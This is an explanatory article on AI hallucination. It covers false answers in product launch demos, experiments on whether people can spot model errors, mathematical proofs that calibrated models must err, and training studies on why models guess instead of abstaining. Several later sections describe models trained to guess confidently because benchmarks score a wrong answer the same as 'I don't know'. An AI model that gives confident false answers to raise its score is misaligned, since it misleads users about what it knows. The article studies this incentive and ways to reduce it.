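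The distinction also affects whether users can catch an error. Dischler pointed out that they "can always check the results and references". Checking would have exposed the errors in SearchGPT's festival dates and Bing's figures on Gap, because the original pages contradicted the answers. If several sites did carry the Gouda figure, a user who checked them would have found the same false number and perhaps felt reassured.

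Reporters at The Verge then found archived copies of the Wisconsin Cheese Mart's website showing that the shop had used the same description since at least 2020, about three years before Google released a chatbot to the public. In *Google's Super Bowl Ad Accidentally Shows Its AI Simply Plagiarizing*, Harrison Dupré wrote that Google might have staged the scene with existing text, someone might have prompted Gemini to reproduce that text, or Gemini might have copied it when asked for something new. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Super Bowl Ad Fiasco Somehow Gets Worse* concluded that Gemini had not written the description.

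The owner, Ken McNulty, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the statistic came from another website and that he had asked Google to change the advertisement (*Wisconsin Cheese Mart featured in national Super Bowl ad*). That explains where the number came from, but it is still unclear what Gemini did with it. If Google staged the scene, no model produced the false sentence, and the supposed hallucination was a human error. Whichever version is true, Google approved a false figure for one of the most expensive advertising slots in the world, and an executive defended it as Gemini's work, apparently without checking where the text had come from.

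### Launches in 2025 and a map in 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI released a launch video for ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on the web. The presenters had it plan a trip to every Major League Baseball stadium in the United States. Its map included one stop in the Gulf of Mexico, and the game times also appeared to be wrong, according to Futurism's *Double Agent*. In the video, the product lead, Yash Kumar, looked at the result and said, "Cool looking map, I guess." Viewers shared a screenshot on Reddit.

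The launch of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 is sometimes listed with these cases but probably doesn't belong there. Futurism's *Off the Charts* described an OpenAI chart of coding test scores in which the bar for GPT-5's 52.8% was almost twice as tall as the bar for an older model's 69.1%, which was the same height as the bar for another model's 30.8%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed tired staff who had been working late, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch*. If that is right, the charts are evidence about human checking rather than about language models. Several people presumably looked at them before the broadcast and missed the errors, even though the numbers were printed on the bars.

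In July 2026, the US State Department used an AI-generated map of Africa in a briefing at the international AIDS conference in Brazil. The map mislabelled every country, according to a Reuters headline collected by the AI Incident Database (2026). The OECD's *US State Department AI-Generated Map Error Causes Misinformation at AIDS Conference* (2026) records that the department took responsibility and that OpenAI, whose tool had produced the image, opened an investigation. The map came from an image generator rather than a chatbot, but as in the earlier cases, its audience included people who could see at once that it was wrong.

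### What people can tell from the answer alone

Gordon suggested that errors at the Bing launch went unnoticed for days because employees and users trust well-written answers. Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues tested that idea in experiments on 301 people. They measured how well people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones using only the text (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024).

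GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school, university and professional knowledge, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers recorded the model probability for each answer (for trivia, by asking the model whether its own answer was true). They chose the questions so that some had a high model probability and others a low one. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, but not the model probability, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

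In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models normally produce. The researchers then took every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer and calculated how often the correct answer had received the higher rating. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every correct answer was rated above every incorrect one.

| Model and questions | Model probability | People's ratings |
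|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' own probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but most of it never reached the readers. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher only about six times in ten. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' overall accuracy. Part of that may come from the choice of questions. Many were difficult for the models, which answered only 50% to 63% correctly, so people who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high. This objection applies less to the scores in the table, which would not change if all of a person's ratings rose by the same amount.

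In the second experiment, with 179 other people, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and varied the length from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Each step up in expressed certainty raised people's confidence in the answer, and the evidence for this was very strong with all three models. Longer answers also raised confidence, but they did not help people find the errors. The separation score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, a difference that could be chance.

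These two effects apply to launch demonstrations. Bing's summary of Gap's results was long and detailed, and it had no hedges, which readers would probably take much as they took "I am sure". Both features would tend to make people trust the summary more, whether or not its figures were right.

Steyvers and colleagues also examined the effect of matching an answer's wording to the model's probability. They reanalyzed the ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those where the two matched, such as a hesitant answer with a low probability or a certain one with a high probability. In that subset, people separated right from wrong answers better than in the first experiment, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. This suggests that readers respond sensibly to signs of doubt in an answer, though the researchers did not test a working product.

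Participants in the multiple-choice groups also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with it 82% of the time. Overruling it didn't help, because they didn't know the subject. They were right in 33% of those cases, while the model was right in 39%.

Most people watching a launch are in the same position. Those who found the errors often knew something relevant, as Harrison did about telescopes, or checked with someone who did, as the Atlantic's reporter did with the box office. The day after the Bing launch, for example, the Associated Press asked Bing for the most important recent event in sport. According to O'Brien, Bing described a thrilling Super Bowl that the Philadelphia Eagles had won 31–28, including the lengths of throws and three songs from the half-time show. The answer sounded as assured as any other, but the game was still four days away, and anyone who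 knew that could see that the whole account was false.

The experiments explain less about the presenters. Steyvers and colleagues told people in the trivia groups not to look anything up, whereas Microsoft's staff could have opened Gap's release, which had been public since November, and Google could have asked any astronomer. They may have failed to check, or missed the errors when they did, because they were watching for something else. A person rehearsing a demonstration wants to see whether the software responds quickly and the page looks good, and a fluent answer can meet both standards and still be wrong. Kumar's remark about the map and Google's highlighting of the worst advice about the camera fit this explanation, but none of the companies has described its review in enough detail to confirm it.

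### Publicised errors and the missing denominator

*AI Gone Wrong* (Mousicos, 2023) is a running list of AI errors that "have made the news", and by October 2026 it had entries for most months since the start of 2023. A list like this can prove that errors get past a company's own review, because one example is enough. The launch cases are strong examples because the companies chose the questions, usually recorded the answers in advance, and had strong reasons to want them right.

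A list like this can't show how often models make errors, because that would require knowing how many answers people checked, including the correct ones. News stories rarely cover correct answers, which makes errors look more common than they are. The list also misses errors in answers nobody checked, which has the opposite effect.

Counts of publicised errors can also rank companies wrongly. Suppose two companies each show 100 answers at their launches, and the first gets 10 wrong while the second gets 20 wrong. If reporters check all of the first company's answers because it is famous, they find 10 errors. If they check only 10 of the second company's answers, chosen at random, they will find about two. The first company then appears five times worse, although its error rate is half as high. Comparisons over time have the same weakness, since fewer stories in a year might mean that the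 products had improved or that editors had lost interest.

The attention an error gets also depends on how easy it is to explain. Most readers can understand and enjoy a one-sentence account of a false claim about cheese or a telescope, but they need some knowledge of accounting to see why an operating margin in a table is wrong. This may be one reason why Bard's mistake came out in two days and Bing's took six. If this is typical, news coverage will tend to miss errors in specialised documents, where a reader may be relying on the answer to make a decision.

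Brereton's review of the Bing demonstration is closer to a fair count because it included the answers he had no complaint about. But it covered only a handful of questions, and Microsoft chose them all.

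## What mathematical proofs show about errors in trained models

A list of publicised mistakes cannot give an error rate, but mathematics can set a minimum under certain conditions. Since 2023, several groups have proved that some kinds of language model must produce false statements. The theorems make very different assumptions, and none of them proves that hallucination is impossible to eliminate, though people often cite them together as if they did.

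### Facts without a pattern

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts with facts that cannot be inferred from other facts. In its invented example, Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews said it was divine. A model that has not read this cannot infer it, and the same is true of a person's birthday. By contrast, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison.

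A model that predicts text well has to give some probability to sentences about what unfamiliar people ate for lunch, because people write such sentences. These probabilities are useful in a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But the model uses the same probabilities to generate text, and a new sentence it generates about what a named person ate last Tuesday is almost certainly false.

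To estimate how many such sentences to expect, Kalai and Vempala needed to know how much of the world's text concerns facts that the training data lacks. Alan Turing devised an estimate for this kind of problem, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the collection. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20 in 100. This is because if the collector removes one butterfly at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of those 20 and that the other 99 don't include its species. The next butterfly is almost the same case, except that it is compared with 100 butterflies instead of 99.

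Now suppose that a training text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays. It mentions 400 well-known people 20 times each, which makes 8,000 statements, and another 2,000 people once each. The singleton rate is 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20%. (It is a share of statements. As a share of people it would be 83%.) So about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people the text has not mentioned. A model that imitates the source will produce such statements equally often, but it has to guess the dates and will be right about once in 365 attempts. Its error rate is therefore about

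20% × 364/365 = 19.9%.

The number of people mentioned once, 2,000, indicates how many people the text left out. A model with a good enough memory could still get all 2,000 of their birthdays right.

The argument depends on the model being calibrated, in a slightly different sense from the usual one. Kalai and Vempala compare the model's probabilities with the frequency of statements in real text, not with the accuracy of answers. Facts that a calibrated model states once in a million statements should, on average, also turn up about once in a million in real text. Their simplest theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

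hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when the training set is large and there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document contains at most one such fact, that the world does not change, and that all the unseen facts are about equally likely. Most of these conditions were chosen to make errors less likely, to show that errors arise even with perfect data. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that some features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might lower the minimum.

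Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is no higher than the singleton rate, so no general proof could raise the minimum error rate by much. Their theorem does not explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data. Invented references to books and articles are a well-known type of hallucination, but most real publications appear in several catalogues and web pages, so Kalai and Vempala suspect another cause, such as a model's limited capacity. Collecting more text may not help with the rarer facts, because in many kinds of data a steady share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows.

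In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns ran controlled simulations in which the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their hallucinations, as one would expect if miscalibration can offset the singleton rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites these simulations as support for the theory. The simulations are much simpler than the training of a commercial model, and the 20% in the birthday example was chosen for illustration rather than measured.

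### From judging statements to generating them

In their September 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to all errors, including those about facts that do follow a pattern. They argue that a model able to generate only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so generating only true statements must be at least as hard as telling the two apart.

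The second task, "Is-It-Valid", is to label statements as valid or not. Every plausible statement on a given subject belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and the other half are picked at random from E.

Any language model can do this task, well or badly, by means of its own probabilities. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the label is "valid". Otherwise it is "error". Kalai and colleagues then prove that

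err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's generated statements that are errors.
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that its probabilities label wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors.
- δ (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between two shares: how much of the model's output lies above the threshold, and how much of the real text does.

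The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately. If the model's probabilities label a false statement "valid", the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because half the test is divided equally among the errors. So the false statement adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The other kind of wrong label is a true statement marked "error". Suppose such statements make up 20% of real text, and therefore 10% of the test, since real text supplies half of it. About 20% of a calibrated model's output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because there are only |V| true statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it must therefore be false.

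Suppose real text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and the training data covers 80 of them. The 100 true statements and "I don't know" all count as valid, so |V| = 101. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so |E| = 36,400. The model states each of the 80 birthdays it has learned 1% of the time. It divides the remaining 20% equally among all 7,300 combinations of the other 20 people and 365 dates, which gives each combination a probability of 1 in 36,500, just below the threshold of 1 in 36,400.

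In a test of 1,000 items, 500 are true, and 100 of those concern the 20 unfamiliar people. The model's probabilities label these 100 wrongly and the other 900 correctly, so err_iiv is 10%. The model places 80% of its output above the threshold, the same share as in real text, so δ is zero. The bound is

2 × 10% − 101/36,400 − 0 = 19.7%,

and the true error rate is 19.9%.

The table compares this model with three others that have learned the same 80 birthdays but do something else with the remaining 20% of their output. The last row assumes that none of the 20 people was born on 1 January.

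| What the model does with the other 20% | δ | Minimum error rate from the bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses dates at random | 0 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Says "I don't know" | 20% | None | 0 |
| Repeats birthdays it has learned | 20% | None | 0 |
| Says "1 January" for each unfamiliar person | 20% | None | 20% |

The second and third models avoid errors by departing from the pattern of real text, in which people do state the other 20 birthdays. The fourth departs just as far but is still wrong 20% of the time. Miscalibration therefore makes a low error rate possible but does not guarantee one.

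### Questions, abstentions and weak models

Kalai and colleagues also prove a version with prompts, since people usually ask a chatbot something. Each prompt has its own valid answers and errors, and the ratio in the formula becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors, so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

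This version also allows for abstentions in the training text. If some of the text says "I don't know", a calibrated model learns to say it equally often. The singleton rate then counts only questions that the text answers exactly once. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, with N training examples, the result is again close to that rate:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term weakens the guarantee when there is little training data. With a singleton rate of 20% and 10,000 examples, the term is about 90%, so the formula gives no minimum error rate. With 100 million examples, the term falls to 1.5%, and a calibrated model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. This minimum is an average over questions asked as often as they occur in the training data. Users would see far fewer errors if they asked mostly about Einstein's birthday, and more if they asked about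 their neighbours.

A model can also do badly on Is-It-Valid because it is a poor model, even when the data has a clear pattern. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". In both cases it predicts the next word from only "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that used more of the preceding words would have no difficulty.

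### Why pretraining favours calibration

The bounds would matter little if δ were usually large, but Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps it small. If a model gives too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down slightly would improve its predictions of the training text. Pretraining makes such improvements, so a large imbalance shouldn't last, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

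GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, provides some evidence for this. On a multiple-choice exam, the probabilities the pretrained model assigned to its answers closely matched how often those answers were correct, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out, however, that calibration on an exam differs from the kind in their theorem, which is hard to measure because one fact can be worded in many ways.

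### The argument from computability

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a broader conclusion with a different argument. They treat a language model as a computable function, which returns an answer to each question after a finite number of steps, and truth as a function that gives each question exactly one correct answer. Under their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

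The proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor developed in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then defines a "truth" in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all the earlier models in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

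The proof by Xu and colleagues needs no assumption about calibration, singletons or the quality of the data. But they construct the truth in the proof to contradict the models, and it need not resemble anything people ask about. They also give some concrete tasks that certain models cannot do, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. The number of strings doubles each time the length grows by one, so a model whose running time grows more slowly must eventually fail. A model can fail this task without saying anything false, though, for example by replying that the list is too long.

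Suzuki, He and colleagues object in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that an infinite number of errors can still be extremely rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from number 21 onwards makes infinitely many errors, but users would see one only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are.

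Their own proof is not very practical either. Its model memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns an empty string for anything else, and they acknowledge that the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. But they offer the proof only as a rebuttal, and it succeeds in showing that frequent errors in a real system come from its data or its algorithm, not from diagonalisation.

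The guarantee also requires users' questions to come from the same distribution as the training examples. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) calls this a closed environment and argues that hallucination is inevitable in an open one. An open environment is a more realistic worry than diagonalisation, because companies publish new results every quarter. But the paper acknowledges that a model could avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by answering "I don't know".

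### Validity and breadth

A third group of theorems concerns what a model can learn from examples of correct statements alone. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) defines a "language" as any infinite set of strings, so it could stand for all the true statements on some subject. An opponent picks one language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. The algorithm can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate the opponent picked and gets no feedback on its own output.

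Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some algorithm will, after a finite time, produce only new and valid strings, even if it never identifies the right language. Suppose there are two candidate languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length, and every example so far has had an even length. An algorithm that produces only even-length strings will make no errors in either case, but it will miss half of the strings if the right language contains them all. In general, their algorithm may avoid errors by keeping to a smaller and smaller part of the language.

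Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that this loss of breadth is often unavoidable. They ask whether a model can, as its training sample grows, eventually produce every valid string it has not seen and no invalid ones. They prove that no model that generates text token by token can do both when examples alone cannot reveal which language on a list of candidates is the right one, as is the case for most interesting lists.

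Full breadth is a very strict requirement. A chatbot that could never state the birthdays of a few thousand obscure people would fail it, though few people would mind. The theorem also assumes that the model learns only from valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a model also given invalid strings, labelled as such, can achieve both breadth and validity for any countable list of candidates. They suggest that post-training feedback could serve this purpose.

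### Why "must err" does not mean "cannot be fixed"

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from these results, using diagonalisation to argue that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". It says that a model facing such questions must either answer wrongly or reveal, by refusing, that it is incomplete. But a model that refuses has not stated anything false, and Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

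Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucinations are inevitable by describing a simple system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It looks up answers such as the chemical symbol for gold, calculates sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, so their theorem implies that it is not calibrated. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone, and only if those models are reasonably well calibrated.

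Such a system might answer very few questions, so *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) studies coverage, meaning how large a class of questions a system can guarantee to answer correctly if it never hallucinates. In the example with 100 people, the model that says "I don't know" covers 80 of them. It loses very few correct answers by abstaining on the other 20, because almost all of its guesses would have been wrong.

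Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, because the model no longer has to imitate its training text. The result depends on what developers reward, and many benchmarks give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. A post-trained model may therefore lose its calibration and still make errors, like the model that answers "1 January".

Retrieval removes another assumption, that the model has to rely on what it learned in training. A birthday that appears once in the training data, or never, is no longer a problem if the system can look it up. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built entirely from the training data could help, because it doesn't depend on how much the model can remember. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem for computable models does not apply to systems that receive outside knowledge. Kalai and colleagues are more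 cautious about search, because it may fail to find the answer and a model rewarded for guessing will still guess.

### How far the proofs reach the Gap figures

The singleton bound concerns facts that a model has to remember, so it does not explain why Bing gave Gap's adjusted operating margin as 5.9% instead of 3.9%. The correct figure was in the company's public release, which the user had asked about. Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" that errors about a source document must occur. If a system can detect a mistake by comparing its answer with the source, it can discard the answer and try again.

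The later bound covers prompts that contain a document, but the minimum error rate it sets for them is probably very low. If the whole release is in the input and the model's probabilities separate true statements about it from false ones in 99% of cases, that minimum is at most 2%. Twelve of the 18 items in Bing's summary and comparison were wrong, mislabelled or unsupported, far more than this minimum.

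But if the system passed on only an excerpt, as the pattern of Bing's errors suggests it may have, and the excerpt left out the operating margin, the model had no more information about that figure than about a stranger's birthday. Even then, the theorems do not imply that it had to give a number, because it could have abstained. The older figures that Bing may have reproduced from 2021 are also unlikely to be singletons, because a large company's results usually appear in its own release, its regulatory filings and many news reports.

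A model can also make errors when the prompt contains all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word has only one. They suggest this is partly because the model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. In the terms of the proof, V3 was a poor model for this task. This corresponds to a high err_iiv in the bound, but someone has to test the model to find out how high.

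## What training experiments show about guessing and overconfidence

The proofs allow a finished assistant to abstain, yet assistants often give answers they have little basis for. In the second half of their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens because developers test models much as schools test students, giving no credit for blank answers. Several groups have since changed how they train a model and measured the effect on guessing. Their results support part of this explanation but also reveal causes unrelated to grading.

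### Why a guess beats a blank

Under binary grading, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A guess at a retailer's operating margin with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, and a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point.

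Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64. The second ranks higher, even though it gave 36 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software fix passes its tests. The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. But under its grading instructions, a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user gets only 3 or 4. "I don't know" would probably get the lower score. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and less prominent tests do give credit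 for "I don't know" answers.

Benchmarks shape models indirectly, because developers keep the methods that raise their scores. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in Nature in 2026. They gave four models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and added a simple safeguard. Each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed.

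| Model | Right, before and after the safeguard | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The shares of wrong answers are differences between two published scores, so rounding may shift them by a point. The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and about a third from Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The experiment shows that this incentive exists, but not that developers have acted on it.

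### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also cause errors when answers aren't graded. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, which often contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reported that models hallucinated more as they learned such facts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They asked each model each factual question several times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and as unknown if it never was. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, using a small version with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

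To measure the damage, the researchers tested the model on known facts that were not in the training set. After one or two passes through the data, it got 93% right. As it went on to memorise the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78%. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 96%. Larger models from Alibaba and Meta showed the same pattern.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations:

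- The examples always contain an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it knows.
- The model has limited room, and new facts push out old ones.
- New facts interfere with the model's internal representation of similar old ones.

To test why learning new facts makes models forget old ones, researchers taught models invented facts about invented places. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42", models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. A general habit of answering or a lack of room to store facts should have done the same damage in both cases, so the best explanation is that the new facts interfere with the old ones.

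That conclusion covers only part of the problem, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model had previously answered correctly. A habit of answering could still explain errors on questions whose answers the model never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues provide some evidence for this in *Stick to What You Know* (2026). They rewrote training answers to keep only the claims that the untuned model could recall consistently. Two small models trained on the rewritten answers, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, made fewer factual errors, and their refusals improved on a test called UnknownBench.

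*PRISM* (2026) describes another cause of the same kind of error, also first reported in 2024. Fine-tuning a model on facts it has stored only weakly can suppress the cues specific to each subject, so the model gives generic, plausible answers even when it has the right one stored.

This kind of forgetting is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalised their model for moving its output probabilities too far from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss on known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. The method also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions, cutting the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7, but it does not change how anyone grades a model for declining to answer.

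### Calibration after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from GPT-4's exam results before and after reinforcement learning. Rewarding right answers can harm calibration even when the reward works as intended.

Suppose that, on many similar questions, a model's best estimate is that option A has a 50% chance of being right, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. A model that picks options in those proportions is right

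0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 36%

of the time. If it always picks A, it is right 50% of the time. Training with rewards therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only half the time. Accuracy goes up and calibration gets worse in the same step.

Some of the lost calibration is easy to restore. Terven and colleagues measured how confident Qwen3-14B, a post-trained model, was in its answers to trivia questions by using the probability it assigned to "True". Its Brier score was 0.314, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by assigning 50% to every answer. They then rescaled the confidence with a two-parameter formula fitted on 500 other questions, and the score improved to 0.189. The model had already given the right answer higher confidence in 78% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, but its confidence figures were on the wrong scale. Rescaling changed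 those figures without changing the order of the answers.

Leading models have also been overconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues told the four models in the SimpleQA experiment how much credit an abstention would earn. At the two highest credit levels, equivalent to deducting three or nine points for each wrong answer, the models abstained more often. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that all four would still have scored better by abstaining on every question.

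One remedy is to make stated confidence part of the reward, for example by subtracting the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence loses 0.4 points on average, while stating 60% loses 0.24. Mehul Damani and colleagues took this approach in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The stated confidence gives readers a useful warning, but the wrong answer still appears.

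### Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning with questions whose answers a computer can check. In April 2025, OpenAI reported higher error rates for o3 and o4-mini than for their predecessor, o1. The result fits the idea that such training encourages guessing, but commercial models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate one cause.

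Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *KARL*, training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, and varying the reward. The binary reward gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Another version also subtracted a point for a wrong answer. Their own method, KARL, rewards abstention only on questions the model seems unable to answer. All figures in the table are percentages of the test questions.

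| Training | Llama: right / wrong / unanswered | Qwen: right / wrong / unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Imitating right answers | 40.0 / 60.0 / 0 | 30.1 / 69.9 / 0 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Penalty for wrong answers | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

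Under the binary reward, both models stopped abstaining altogether, as the incentive argument predicts, but only Qwen gave more wrong answers. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions before training, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama's fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. It had rarely abstained, and the training made it better at producing right answers.

Imitation training eliminated abstention as completely as the binary reward did, and left both models with more wrong answers. Nobody scored the models' own answers during this training, so examples that never include "I don't know" were enough to stop the models from abstaining.

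Terven and colleagues made a similar comparison earlier in their work, using two models of 1.7 billion parameters and one of 14 billion. On a score that penalises wrong answers, training with a penalty for errors did better than training with a binary reward in all six pairings of model and question set. But only one of the six results from training with the penalty was better than the score for abstaining on every question.

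GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, guesses less than o4-mini. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had not abstained more because it knew less. Guessing added about 62 answers per 100 questions for GPT-5-mini, but fewer than six of them were right, which means it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

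### Too much abstention or none at all

If a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns a, and a wrong answer costs w, answering pays when

p > (a + w) ÷ (1 + w).

With a binary reward, a and w are both zero, so answering is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right. With the penalty that Gao and colleagues used, w is 1, and answering is worthwhile only when that chance is above 50%. The formula identifies the behaviour that would maximise reward, but training often produces different behaviour.

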